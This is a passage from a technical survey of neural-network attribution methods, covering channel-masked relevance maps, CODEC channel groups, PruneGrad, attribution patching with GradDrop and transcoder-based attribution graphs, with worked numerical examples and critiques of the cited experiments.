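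A high context score can be harmless, because a network can't find the edge of a horse without using the pixels just outside it. Boxes usually contain some background, so a channel that responds to grass between the horse's legs could get a low score and appear to describe the horse.

### Single units in a network that reads DNA

A person can often guess what a channel responds to from its map over an image, but this is much harder with DNA. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) applies CRP to a network that takes 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 12 cell types. Accessible DNA is open to the proteins that switch genes on and off, and these proteins recognize short patterns called motifs.

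The paper masks every channel of a layer except one, so relevance can reach the input only through that channel. The resulting map shows which letters contribute to the prediction for a given cell type through that channel. In a second kind of map, relevance starts at the channel instead of the output. This map shows what the channel detects, whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

Before drawing maps, the paper selects units with a statistical test. The test checks whether a unit's relevance contains information about the measured differences between cell types beyond what the rest of the layer provides. The procedure groups similar units into a tree, tests the largest groups first, and tests the parts of a group only if the whole group passes. If the tests' assumptions hold, this limits the probability of even one false selection across all five layers to 2.5%. By contrast, the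 brain-scan studies tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The procedure selected 112 of the network's 352 units. For each selected unit and cell type, the paper gathered up to 500 DNA sequences in which the unit had the most relevance, extracted recurring patterns from the maps, and looked up the closest motif in a database. Some match is likely in a database of 1,019 motifs, so the fit between the matches and the cell types is better evidence. For example, units selected for the endoderm matched the motif of GATA2, a protein with a known role there. The network had no information about motifs during training.

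The maps alone would not have been enough to select the channels. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* also describes a simulation with 32 units, each of which detects one random motif. Eight of the units are shortcuts, meaning that the network uses them although their motifs have no effect on the true outcome. In one run, five of the eight units with the most relevance were shortcuts, and their maps were as clean as those of the real units. The test picked the eight units that were both used and informative. A sharp map of one channel is good evidence of what the channel detects, but not of whether the network is right to use it.

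Someone could run the same tests with a confounder as the target to choose units for removal instead of inspection. They would have to be careful with units that duplicate each other, because neither adds much information to the other. In simulations where pairs of motifs were correlated at 0.9, the procedure found almost every pair with as few as 200 sequences, but to detect the individual units reliably it needed 2,000 when testing activations and 4,000 when testing relevance. Masking the whole group that the test identifies would therefore be safer, since masking only one of two duplicates leaves the other in the map.

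## Groups of channels in an image classifier and a model of the retina

Channels often work together, so mapping a group of them can make more sense than mapping one. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) present CODEC in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. The method automatically groups channels by their effects on the output, then sends the gradient back through one group to show which pixels that group uses. The researchers applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and to a model of the retina.

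### Finding the groups

CODEC first measures how much each hidden unit contributes to the score of the network's top-ranked class. Melander and colleagues use Integrated Gradients for this, so a unit's contribution is its total conductance. Adding up the contributions of the units in a channel gives one number per channel for each image.

They did this for the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They used only ten steps per image, so the contributions may not add up exactly to the change in score.

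A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, then groups channels that contribute together. Its input is the list of channel contributions for one image. Each component is a list of channel weights, which Melander and colleagues call a mode. For example, if two modes have weights (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), an image with both modes has channel contributions of about (4, 3, 3). The second channel belongs to both modes, so adding the maps of the two groups would count it twice.

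The autoencoder reproduced the contributions well, with an average R² of 0.85. However, Melander and colleagues gave it only the positive contributions, which raised the top score, so a channel that mainly suppresses the predicted class would not appear in any group.

The autoencoder had no access to the class labels, yet many of its groups were active mainly for one class. In the middle layers, these groups matched the classes more closely than groups found the same way from activations.

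### The input map

To draw a map for group m, Melander and colleagues choose the channels with the largest weights in the mode and compute, for each pixel,

Cᵢ = xᵢ · Σ (∂y/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ)

where y is the output and the sum covers every position h in every chosen channel. This is the masked gradient multiplied by the input, with all the other channels masked. The weights in the mode only determine which channels to include, and all the included channels then count fully.

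Melander and colleagues state that summing the map over pixels recovers the group's contribution. This is true by definition if the contribution means gradient times input, divided among the hidden units. But they found the groups with Integrated Gradients and switched to gradient times input for the maps to save computation. The two methods can give different totals. For example, suppose a network has one pixel x, one hidden unit h = ReLU(x − 1) and output s = 2h. With x = 3 and a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives 6 and Integrated Gradients gives 4.

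| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Score | 4 |
| Contribution of h by Integrated Gradients | 4 |
| Sum of the map | 6 |

The map is computed as if the score rose by 2 for every unit of x, but the ReLU is off until x reaches 1. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, use an identity that accounts for the difference. The output of a ReLU network equals gradient times input plus the sum, over all biases, of each bias times the output's gradient with respect to it. Here the output is 6 + 2 × (−1) = 4.

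With a zero baseline, the two totals would agree for a ReLU network that had no biases. Scaling the image would scale every hidden value by the same factor, so no ReLU would switch on or off along the path and the gradient would stay constant. But ResNet-50's batch normalization layers shift the hidden values as biases do. Melander and colleagues don't report how much the totals differ in practice.

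A second discrepancy is that the groups explain the top score, but the maps use the gradient of the class probability, which the network computes from all the class scores with a nonlinear function, softmax. Suppose there are two classes, and the difference between their scores rises in proportion to the input, from 0 for a zero input to 4 for the image. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.98, so Integrated Gradients assigns 0.48 to the input. Gradient times input gives only 0.07, because the probability has almost levelled off at the image. The gradient of the probability also gives credit for lowering a rival class's score, which the groups don't account for.

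The displayed maps don't preserve the sum, because Melander and colleagues separate positive and negative terms before adding up the channels and display only the positive ones. In the earlier network with a cancelling pixel, the terms for pixel 2 were 2 and −2. A map of both features made this way would give pixel 2 a score of 2, although it has no effect on the output.

They then smooth the map, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by 7 and cap it at 1. Any pixel above a seventh of the maximum therefore appears at full strength. They use the result as a mask over the photograph, so the picture will contain recognizable objects whether or not the map is accurate.

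### Deleting the group or keeping only it

Melander and colleagues tested the groups by intervening on ResNet-50. For each class, they took the mode that correlated best with the class label and either deleted its highest-weighted channels or kept only those channels. They compared the network's accuracy on that class with its accuracy on another class chosen at random.

Deleting 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two modes that best matched "black widow" (a kind of spider), removed most of the network's ability to recognize black widows. Its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognize black widows and little else. Deleting channels for all dog breeds together had a similar effect on dogs.

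Across the classes, the network stopped recognizing the class after fewer deletions when the channel groups were found from contributions rather than activations. The difference was most striking in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. In its deeper layers, deleting the channels chosen by activation harmed recognition of other classes more than recognition of the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active channels there may work against the class they represent.

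These results are good evidence that contributions identify the channels that matter better than activations do. They are weaker evidence for the autoencoder, because the tests don't compare it with deleting the channels with the highest average contribution for the class. Melander and colleagues also found, selected and tested the groups on the same 50,000 images, of which only 50 show each class. New images would give a fairer estimate of how well the deletions work.

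The deletion tests check only the choice of channels, and the input maps have no comparable test. Melander and colleagues show plausible examples for two modes associated with violins, one of which highlights shiny wood and the other hands, including in photographs of other objects. To test the maps, someone could blur the highlighted pixels and compare the change in the refactored network's score with the change from blurring random pixels.

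### The retina

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a three-layer network that predicts how retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, respond to natural scenes. The network's first two layers have eight channels each. Earlier research found that its hidden units correlate strongly with recordings from real interneurons, the cells between the eye's light receptors and its ganglion cells, though the network wasn't trained on those recordings.

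The retina model has no top class, so the attributions measure each unit's contribution to surprisal, which is higher when the cells' combined response is further from its average. A unit can therefore contribute positively by making cells unusually quiet.

Different modes drove the cells at different times. Grouping the cells by the modes that drove them gave much the same three clusters in both layers. Melander and colleagues also looked at each cell's instantaneous receptive field, which is the gradient of its response with respect to the image at one moment. Different cells could have similar receptive fields when a single mode was active. When several modes were active, a cell's receptive field varied with the combination of modes, from a spot with a contrasting surround to stripes and textures.

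These receptive fields are full gradients at selected moments, computed without masking the other modes, so a field recorded when one mode was active can still include paths through channels outside it. Melander and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for experiments on real retinas. Deleting a mode's channels in the model could provide a first check. If the receptive field stayed unchanged at the moments when only that mode was active, the mode could not be its source.

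### Deleting units before taking the gradient

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method, PruneGrad, designed to reduce noise in saliency maps. For each image, PruneGrad scores every hidden unit by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, removes the lowest-scoring units from the forward pass, and computes the map from the gradient of the smaller network. Removing about 70% of the units in ResNet-50 changed the output by 15% on average.

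Deleting a unit sets it to zero, which can turn later units on or off and so change the gradients of the remaining units. For example, let h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and s = 5h₁ + 3·ReLU(h₁ − h₂), with input (1, 2). The ReLU receives −1, so it is off.

| Treatment of h₂ | Score | Gradient for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone, masked or fixed at 2 | 5 | (5, 0) |
| Deleted | 8 | (8, 0) |

The feature h₂ keeps the ReLU off, so deleting it turns the ReLU on. Its gradient is zero, though, so it appears to contribute nothing.

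PruneGrad avoids this problem because it also deletes the silent ReLU, but it can still turn off a remaining unit. If a unit computes ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 5) and both features equal 2, deleting h₂ lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1. The path from h₁ through that unit then disappears from the map, whereas masking h₂ would have preserved it. In a ReLU network where no remaining unit switches off and max-pooling picks the same values as before, the slopes stay the same and PruneGrad gives exactly the masked gradient.

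Other ways of pruning can preserve a network's output while changing how the network computes it. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, designed a deliberately bad algorithm that deletes active units in steps while trying to keep the output the same. When 10% of the units in VGG-16 remained, about 69% of those had been silent in the original network, compared with about 8% for a published method of finding important pathways at its best setting. A preserved score therefore doesn't show that the remaining units produced it originally. The same applies to Melander and colleagues' test of keeping only one group, because deleting most of a layer could have activated silent units in later layers.

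PruneGrad's maps, unlike CODEC's, went through several tests. When the researchers randomized the network's weights, the maps changed as much as the plain gradient did. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the original network's output changed less than with the other methods tested. They also removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network. Accuracy fell further with PruneGrad than with Integrated Gradients, although Grad-CAM did better than the basic version of PruneGrad. Because retraining produces a different network, this last test measures how useful the pixels are for learning the task more than which pixels the original network used.

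Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned network's gradient doesn't reflect the original network's local sensitivity. PruneGrad is designed to remove units that contribute little, so a confounder that strongly affects the prediction would pass its selection step and remain in the map.

### Learning the mask for each image

Disentangled Masked Backpropagation, a method by Ruiz and colleagues, learns a backward mask for each image without changing the forward pass. The mask assigns every unit a number between 0 and 1. One backward pass multiplies the gradients by these numbers, and a second multiplies them by one minus these numbers. The method adjusts the mask so that the first pass carries as much positive contribution as possible and the second as much negative contribution.

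If only one layer has a mask and every number in it is 0 or 1, each path belongs to one pass or the other. In the first section's two-pixel network, h₁ would contribute 15 to the positive pass and h₂ would contribute −3 to the negative pass. With masks in several layers, some paths run through a positive unit in one layer and a negative one in another, so neither pass includes them. Ruiz and colleagues treat these mixed paths as noise and leave them out of the map.

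The training also pushes the total contribution of the omitted paths towards zero. But large contributions might cancel to give that total, and the omitted paths could still matter if the image changed.

Ruiz and colleagues tested the maps by starting with a blurred image and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first, to see how quickly the original network recognized the target class. In a second test, they restored the lowest-scoring pixels first and checked for other classes in the image. Averaged over both tests, two datasets and two networks, the method scored 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM and 0.23 for gradient times input. Grad-CAM did better for VGG-16 on ImageNet, at 0.48 against 0.41. When they randomized the network's last layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the original ones. The method's main drawback is that it takes about 20 seconds per image.

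### Maps through sparse autoencoder features

Researchers more often train sparse autoencoders on a layer's activations than on its contributions. Each autoencoder feature is then a combination of units that ideally represents one concept. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, send attributions for a language model back to its input through such features. The model classifies people as healthy or as having Alzheimer's disease from text descriptions of their clinical records. For input dimension k, the score is

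Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ · (∂aᵢ/∂xₖ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and ψᵢ is its importance to the prediction. Setting ψᵢ to zero removes the feature from the map.

If ψᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to the feature, the formula is the chain rule. Mamalakis and colleagues also allow other measures of importance, which change what the result means. Suppose a = 3x and s = a, with x = 2. The gradient is 3, and gradient times input is 6. If ψ is the feature's activation times its gradient, also 6, the formula gives 18, which is neither the sensitivity nor a share of the score. The autoencoder also reconstructs the layer imperfectly, so the formula leaves out whatever the features don't capture.

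The main experiments measure how concentrated and stable the attributions are, but not whether deleting the highlighted tokens changes the prediction. Adding the autoencoder barely changed the stability of gradient times activation. Stability improved much more when Mamalakis and colleagues combined the autoencoder with a second network that learns to produce explanations, but that network's training objective included the same stability measures. They also asked ChatGPT to interpret the highlighted text, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. ChatGPT found more clinically meaningful patterns when the method used the autoencoder.

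*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses how to choose features. It ranks autoencoder features in a sentiment classifier by SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and compares these rankings with the effects of deleting or amplifying the features. Like CODEC's deletion tests, this comparison can show which features affect the prediction, but not which words activate them.

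In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) study what activates a feature in a vision transformer. They compute attributions for the feature's activation instead of the network's output. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active at a patch of background floor, but its attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They tested the maps by adding patches to a blank image in order of importance. Patches chosen by attribution restored the feature's activation much better than the patches where the feature was most active. This confirms that the maps help locate what activates a feature, whether or not the feature affects the model's output.

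## Effects that cancel in a language model: dropping the gradient layer by layer

The earlier masks leave units out of a map on purpose. GradDrop, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed in *AtP*, instead blocks gradients in a language model to find important units that the full gradient misses. A unit can raise the output by one route and lower it by another. If these effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can make the unit appear to do nothing.

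### Estimating patches from one gradient

Activation patching replaces a unit's value with its value from another prompt. This takes one forward pass per unit, and every neuron has a separate value at every token. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron values for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

Attribution patching estimates all of these results at once. If a unit has the value h on the original prompt and h′ on the other one, the estimated change in the score s is

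(h′ − h) · ∂s/∂h

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. Two forward passes supply the values and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. In the two-pixel network, changing h₂ from 3 to 1 gives (1 − 3) × (−1) = 2. This matches the measured rise in the score from 12 to 14, because the predictor is linear.

The formula is gradient times input, with the other prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. It gives an input attribution when applied to the numbers that represent a token at the model's input. Kramár and colleagues instead use it to score internal units, such as neurons or attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens).

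### How accurate the estimates are

The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two values. Suppose a unit's value h feeds into ReLU(h − 5), and patching changes h from 4 to 8. The ReLU is off at h = 4, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, but the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 3.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports an early comparison of the estimated and measured effects of patching each connection between components in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27.

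The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. However, the R² was 0.27, which means a correlation of 0.52. With that correlation, a regression slope of 0.531 implies that the two sets of scores had almost the same spread, so the shallow slope could come from scatter alone. The outliers are better evidence of overestimation. When Syed and colleagues changed the patched values gradually for these outliers, the effect levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the full effect.

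The estimates were still useful for ranking. Averaged over three tasks, they were better than a method based on activation patching at recovering the components that earlier researchers had identified.

The accuracy of the estimates varies widely in more recent tests. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of measured effects, with a median of 29%. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and measured effects in two robot-control models. In one model, they correlated at 0.946. In the other, changes involving direction had the largest positive estimated effect but a negative measured effect.

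Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching only to choose which units to patch. They rank the units by the size of the estimate and patch the highest-ranked ones. This exposes any unit whose estimate is too high, but a unit whose estimate is far too low may never be patched. They found two common causes of such misses: flat stretches like the one in the ReLU example, which occur mainly in attention, and cancellation.

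### Direct and indirect effects

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. A change in one unit can therefore affect the output directly, by staying in the residual stream until the end, or indirectly, by changing what later layers add. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

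Suppose patching a unit has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so the total effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but makes the indirect effect 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. This 10% error makes the estimated total ten times too small, and the unit drops far down the ranking.

The cancelling pixel in the earlier hand-worked example really had no effect on the score, but here the real effects cancel only partly, and the estimation error removes most of what is left.

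### The algorithm

GradDrop interrupts the cancellation by removing one layer's routes at a time:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the values of the units.
2. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient on that layer's output set to zero. The gradient can still flow around the layer through the residual stream.
3. Use the new gradients to calculate the attribution patching estimate for every unit.
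4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the model's L layers.
5. For each unit, add up the absolute values of the L estimates and divide by L − 1.

If Îₗ is the estimate with layer l dropped, the combined score for one pair of prompts is

(1 / (L − 1)) · Σₗ |Îₗ|

The divisor is L − 1 because a unit's estimate is always zero when its own layer is dropped. A unit that affects the output only directly has the same estimate in the other L − 1 passes, so its score stays the same.

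For the unit above, suppose that it is in the first layer of a four-layer model and that its whole indirect effect runs through layer 2:

| Layer dropped | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 |

GradDrop gives (0 + 10 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 3.4. This is no better than 0.1 as an estimate of the true effect of 1, but it moves the unit up the ranking, and patching can then measure the effect properly. The increase is smaller in deeper models because only one pass exposes the cancellation. With 36 layers, the score would be about 0.38.

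Two indirect effects can also cancel, and GradDrop can expose this if they run through different layers. If both run through the same layer, dropping that layer's gradient removes both, and the unit stays hidden. Kramár and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that GradDrop would miss a cancellation entirely.

For a model with L layers, GradDrop adds L backward passes to attribution patching. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes, because dropping a layer leaves the gradients above it unchanged. With 36 layers, that is 18.5 passes instead of 36.

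### Finding units instead of removing them

Setting the gradient on a layer's output to zero is the same operation as masking a feature in a brain-scan map, but the purpose is different. Zhao and colleagues wanted their final map to exclude the masked features. GradDrop masks each layer in only one of the L passes, and the combined score is meant to help find units with a large effect in the complete model. The method doesn't require choosing in advance which layers to leave out.

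Each score belongs to a token's position, but the scores are not an input map either, because attention has moved information between tokens by the middle layers. A high-scoring neuron at "Barcelona" may be responding partly to earlier words.

GradDrop can also raise the score of a unit whose effects really do cancel. If the indirect effect in the example were −10, patching the unit would change nothing, but GradDrop would still give it a score of 3.3. Kramár and colleagues count only the total effect as important, so they would discard this unit after patching it. But they acknowledge that later layers sometimes compensate for a change, which can make a unit that normally contributes to the output look unimportant.

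### Tests on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the first pair of prompts, one named Barcelona and the other Beijing, and the model had to supply the country. The second pair tested whether the model could identify which of two people received a drink, and the third used unrelated passages of text. They also used two larger sets of prompts, including 120 pairs about who received something.

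They scored either individual neurons or the parts of attention heads, and measured how patching changed the log probability of the correct next token. They compared attribution patching with four ways of searching by activation patching alone:

- patching units one at a time in random order
- patching random groups and comparing the results with and without each unit
- patching fixed blocks and then searching the blocks with the largest effects
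- searching in the same way through blocks nested inside larger blocks

Kramár and colleagues report how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify a given number of the most important units, rather than a single count of rescued units. Attribution patching did better than all four alternatives. Adding GradDrop and a separate correction for attention, a combination they call AtP*, improved it further by finding units it had missed. The remaining misses mattered much less when the target was 90% of the important units instead of all of them, so they were a small minority of those units.

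For attention, most of the improvement came from the separate correction. GradDrop helped most clearly with neurons in the largest model on the Barcelona prompt, where it moved the most important missed neurons much higher in the ranking. Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was responsible by dividing the size of each neuron's direct effect by that of its total effect. For the three most significant misses that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0.

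The first two ratios fit the explanation well. At 12.2, the indirect effect so nearly cancels the direct one that an error of 8% or 9% in the indirect effect could reduce the estimate to zero. At 5.35, the error would have to be between 16% and 23%. The median ratio among units with any direct effect was only 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled. Two indirect effects may have cancelled each other, but the ratio provides no evidence of that.

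The extra backward passes are not always worthwhile. Cancellation depends heavily on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs already makes missing a unit less likely. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single pairs and leave it out of their recommendations for larger sets.

They also offer a way to check for remaining misses by patching random groups of units. The results give an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on how large an effect any low-ranked unit could have, without patching every unit.

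### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most later comparisons leave GradDrop out. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses plain attribution patching as a baseline, without either of the changes that Kramár and colleagues proposed. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares several gradient methods, but not GradDrop, on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating the parts of a model responsible for a task. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the best method mainly about whole blocks of neurons, and much less about attention heads. Kramár and colleagues had warned that gradient estimates might be less reliable for large components.

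Researchers have more often tried to improve the estimates with more information about how the output changes between the two prompts. Some use Integrated Gradients, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes as a remedy for flat stretches near the original prompt. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) also recommends Integrated Gradients, after finding that attribution patching's estimates correlated negatively with measured effects at the end of training.

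Zhang and Wang instead add a correction for curvature, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in a unit's values and H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives with respect to those values. In the example above, the correction is meant to bring the indirect effect back from −9.9 towards −9. GradDrop does not correct that error, but it makes the unit easier to notice.

On a task about identifying people in a sentence, the correction reduced the error for GPT-2 from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it to 12th.

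Zhang and Wang argue that the fixes proposed by Kramár and colleagues are inadequate because they account only for curvature close to the patched unit. This may be true of the attention correction, but GradDrop uses no curvature and works by changing the routes through later layers. Zhang and Wang also omitted the combined method from their results because it scores units at a different level of detail, so their experiments don't show how GradDrop compares.

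Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, directly compared GradDrop with plain attribution patching on neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 14,336 neurons per layer. They used one method or the other to choose which neurons to patch, and kept the plain estimates for the rest. The attention correction doesn't affect neurons, so the comparison isolates GradDrop.

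The paper's method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of neurons, finds the median error of their estimates and corrects the estimates for all unpatched neurons by that amount. It uses its remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total measured effect, with seconds per layer in brackets.

| Method | Identifying people | Recalling facts | Subject–verb agreement |
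|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474 (0.29) | 1.828 (0.28) | 1.404 (0.29) |
| Plain ranking, then patching | 1.292 (2.61) | 1.725 (1.29) | 0.909 (1.67) |
| GradDrop ranking, then patching | 1.286 (3.46) | 1.721 (2.69) | 0.898 (2.62) |
| Guided-AP | 0.952 (2.69) | 1.230 (1.30) | 0.723 (1.64) |

GradDrop barely reduced the error and took longer. Guided-AP did much better because many neurons' errors had the same sign, so one correction improved thousands of estimates.

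However, this was a weak test of whether GradDrop can find missed neurons. Zhang and colleagues report that the plain ranking already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so there were few left for GradDrop to find. They also measured the difference between the model's raw scores for two possible answers, whereas Kramár and colleagues had used log probability. Kramár and colleagues noted that this difference might favour plain attribution patching because it involves one less nonlinear step.

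## Language models with attention and normalization held fixed

GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. Several other methods for language models block it in every layer at once, but only through the calculation of attention weights, which set how much each token draws from the others, and of normalization factors, which rescale the model's values before each step. Treating these weights and factors as constants makes most of the network linear for a given prompt, so a researcher can divide a score exactly among the features behind it. However, anything that affected the score only through those two calculations gets no credit.

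### What a fixed attention weight leaves out

An attention head computes a query at the token that is reading, and a key and a value at every token it can read from. Multiplying the query by a key gives that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights are the attention pattern. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

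output = Σᵢ Aᵢ · vᵢ, where A = softmax(q·k₁, q·k₂, …)

In this hand-worked example, an attention head reads from two tokens. The query is 1, the keys are ln 3 (about 1.1) and 0, and the values are 8 and 4. The softmax gives weights of ¾ and ¼, so the output is 6 + 1 = 7. The table compares the effect of setting each quantity to zero with two estimates, each of which multiplies a quantity by its gradient.

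| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Key 1 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured fall in output | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Estimate with attention fixed | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Estimate with the ordinary gradient | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.6 |

With the attention weights fixed, the head is a linear function of the values, and the estimates add up to the output. But the key and the query get estimates of zero, although deleting either one makes the head attend equally to both tokens and lowers the output to 6. The ordinary gradient gives the key and the query nonzero estimates, but then the estimates no longer add up to the output.

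The key still affects the fixed map indirectly, because it set the weight of ¾. If the key had been zero, the first value would have received an attribution of 4 instead of 6. The same thing happened in the refactored networks, where a removed feature still scaled the others.

How much an attribution map misses when attention is held fixed depends on the task. If a head chooses between two tokens with equal values, the choice doesn't affect its output, so the map misses nothing. If a model has to find one name among several in a long document, the main difficulty may be choosing the right token, but the map shows only that the head copied the name.

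### Normalization denominators

Language models also normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP step (the MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler version, divides by their root mean square, R. The division makes both nonlinear, because the denominator depends on all the token's numbers.

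Suppose a token has only two numbers, 1 and 7. Their mean square is 25, so its square root R is 5 and the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. The gradient of the first output is 0.196 with respect to the first number and −0.028 with respect to the second. Multiplying each gradient by its number gives contributions of 0.196 and −0.196, which add to zero.

Gradient times input always gives contributions through RMSNorm that sum to zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero. This is because doubling both numbers also doubles the denominator, which leaves the output unchanged. With the denominator fixed at 5, the contributions are 0.2 and 0, which add up to the output.

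Fixing the denominator hides a large number's influence on all the others. Deleting the 7 would shrink R to 0.71 and raise the first output from 0.2 to 1.41, but the fixed version predicts no change. The ordinary gradient isn't much better here, predicting a rise to only 0.4.

### Attribution graphs

With attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, the MLPs are the main nonlinear part left. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, builds a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.

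The replacement is imperfect, so the method adds the transcoder's error on the current prompt back in as a constant. For that prompt, the replacement model then gives the same output as the original. An attribution graph records how its active features affect one another and the model's scores for possible next tokens. The contribution of a source feature to a target is

contribution = a · (g · d)

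where a is the source's activation, d is the direction in which it writes to the residual stream, and g is the gradient of the target's input at that point. The gradient doesn't pass through any features in between, so each edge in the graph is a direct effect, and indirect effects appear as chains of edges. One backward pass from a target gives the contributions of all earlier features, and together with the errors, the input tokens and a constant they add up exactly to the target's input.

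According to its PyPI page, the open library *circuit-tracer* draws such graphs for any model with suitable transcoders. It computes the direct effect of every active feature, error and input token on every other feature and on the output.

The method treats every attention pattern and normalization denominator as a constant, whatever it represents, because its sums only work that way. It may therefore fix the step the researcher wanted to understand. In the brain-scan studies, by contrast, researchers removed features because of their relationship with a confounder.

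Features at different tokens can affect each other only through attention, so every edge between tokens depends on a fixed attention pattern. The main limitation is therefore that the graph cannot show why a head attended to a particular token, only that information moved from that token to another.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

The sums are exact only for the replacement model, so they cannot show that a graph describes the original model. Users can test this with *circuit-tracer* by setting features to chosen values and seeing how the output changes.

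Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, ran tests of this kind on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, they drew one graph to explain the next token and another to explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's hidden values. The next token doesn't always reflect the concept. For example, if the prompt is a report that quotes an abusive message, the hidden values may encode the toxicity even though the model continues with a harmless word such as "removed".

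They then deleted the features that appeared in only one graph. For toxicity in Gemma, deleting the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features found only in the token's graph changed the next token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. Across the four concepts they studied in Gemma, deleting the token-only features changed the next token in 92% to 100% of cases.

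The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Deleting the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases in Gemma, and in Llama it had almost no effect on the probe's score. None of the four conditions that Palit and colleagues compared deleted the same number of randomly chosen features, so it is hard to say how much of the 100% comes from good selection and how much from the damage that any deletion of that size would do. These deletions also don't test the graph's edges. A direct test would change one feature and check whether the next feature in the graph moved by the predicted amount.

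### Three ways to treat attention

Relevance propagation can make similar substitutions without training a transcoder. Rezaei Jafari (2025), in *RelP*, takes the attribution patching formula and replaces its gradient with one that follows relevance rules. As Arora and colleagues set them out, there are four:

- Normalization denominators are constants.
- Smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x, treat that factor as a constant.
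- When the network multiplies two signals, each gets half of its usual gradient.
- Attention weights are constants.

The halving prevents double counting. If a unit computes 3 × 4 = 12, gradient times input assigns 12 to each factor, for a total of 24. Halving both gradients brings the total back to 12.

Rezaei Jafari tested RelP on a task in which GPT-2 Large must identify which person in a sentence received something. RelP's estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with measured patching effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. RelP needs no more forward or backward passes than attribution patching.

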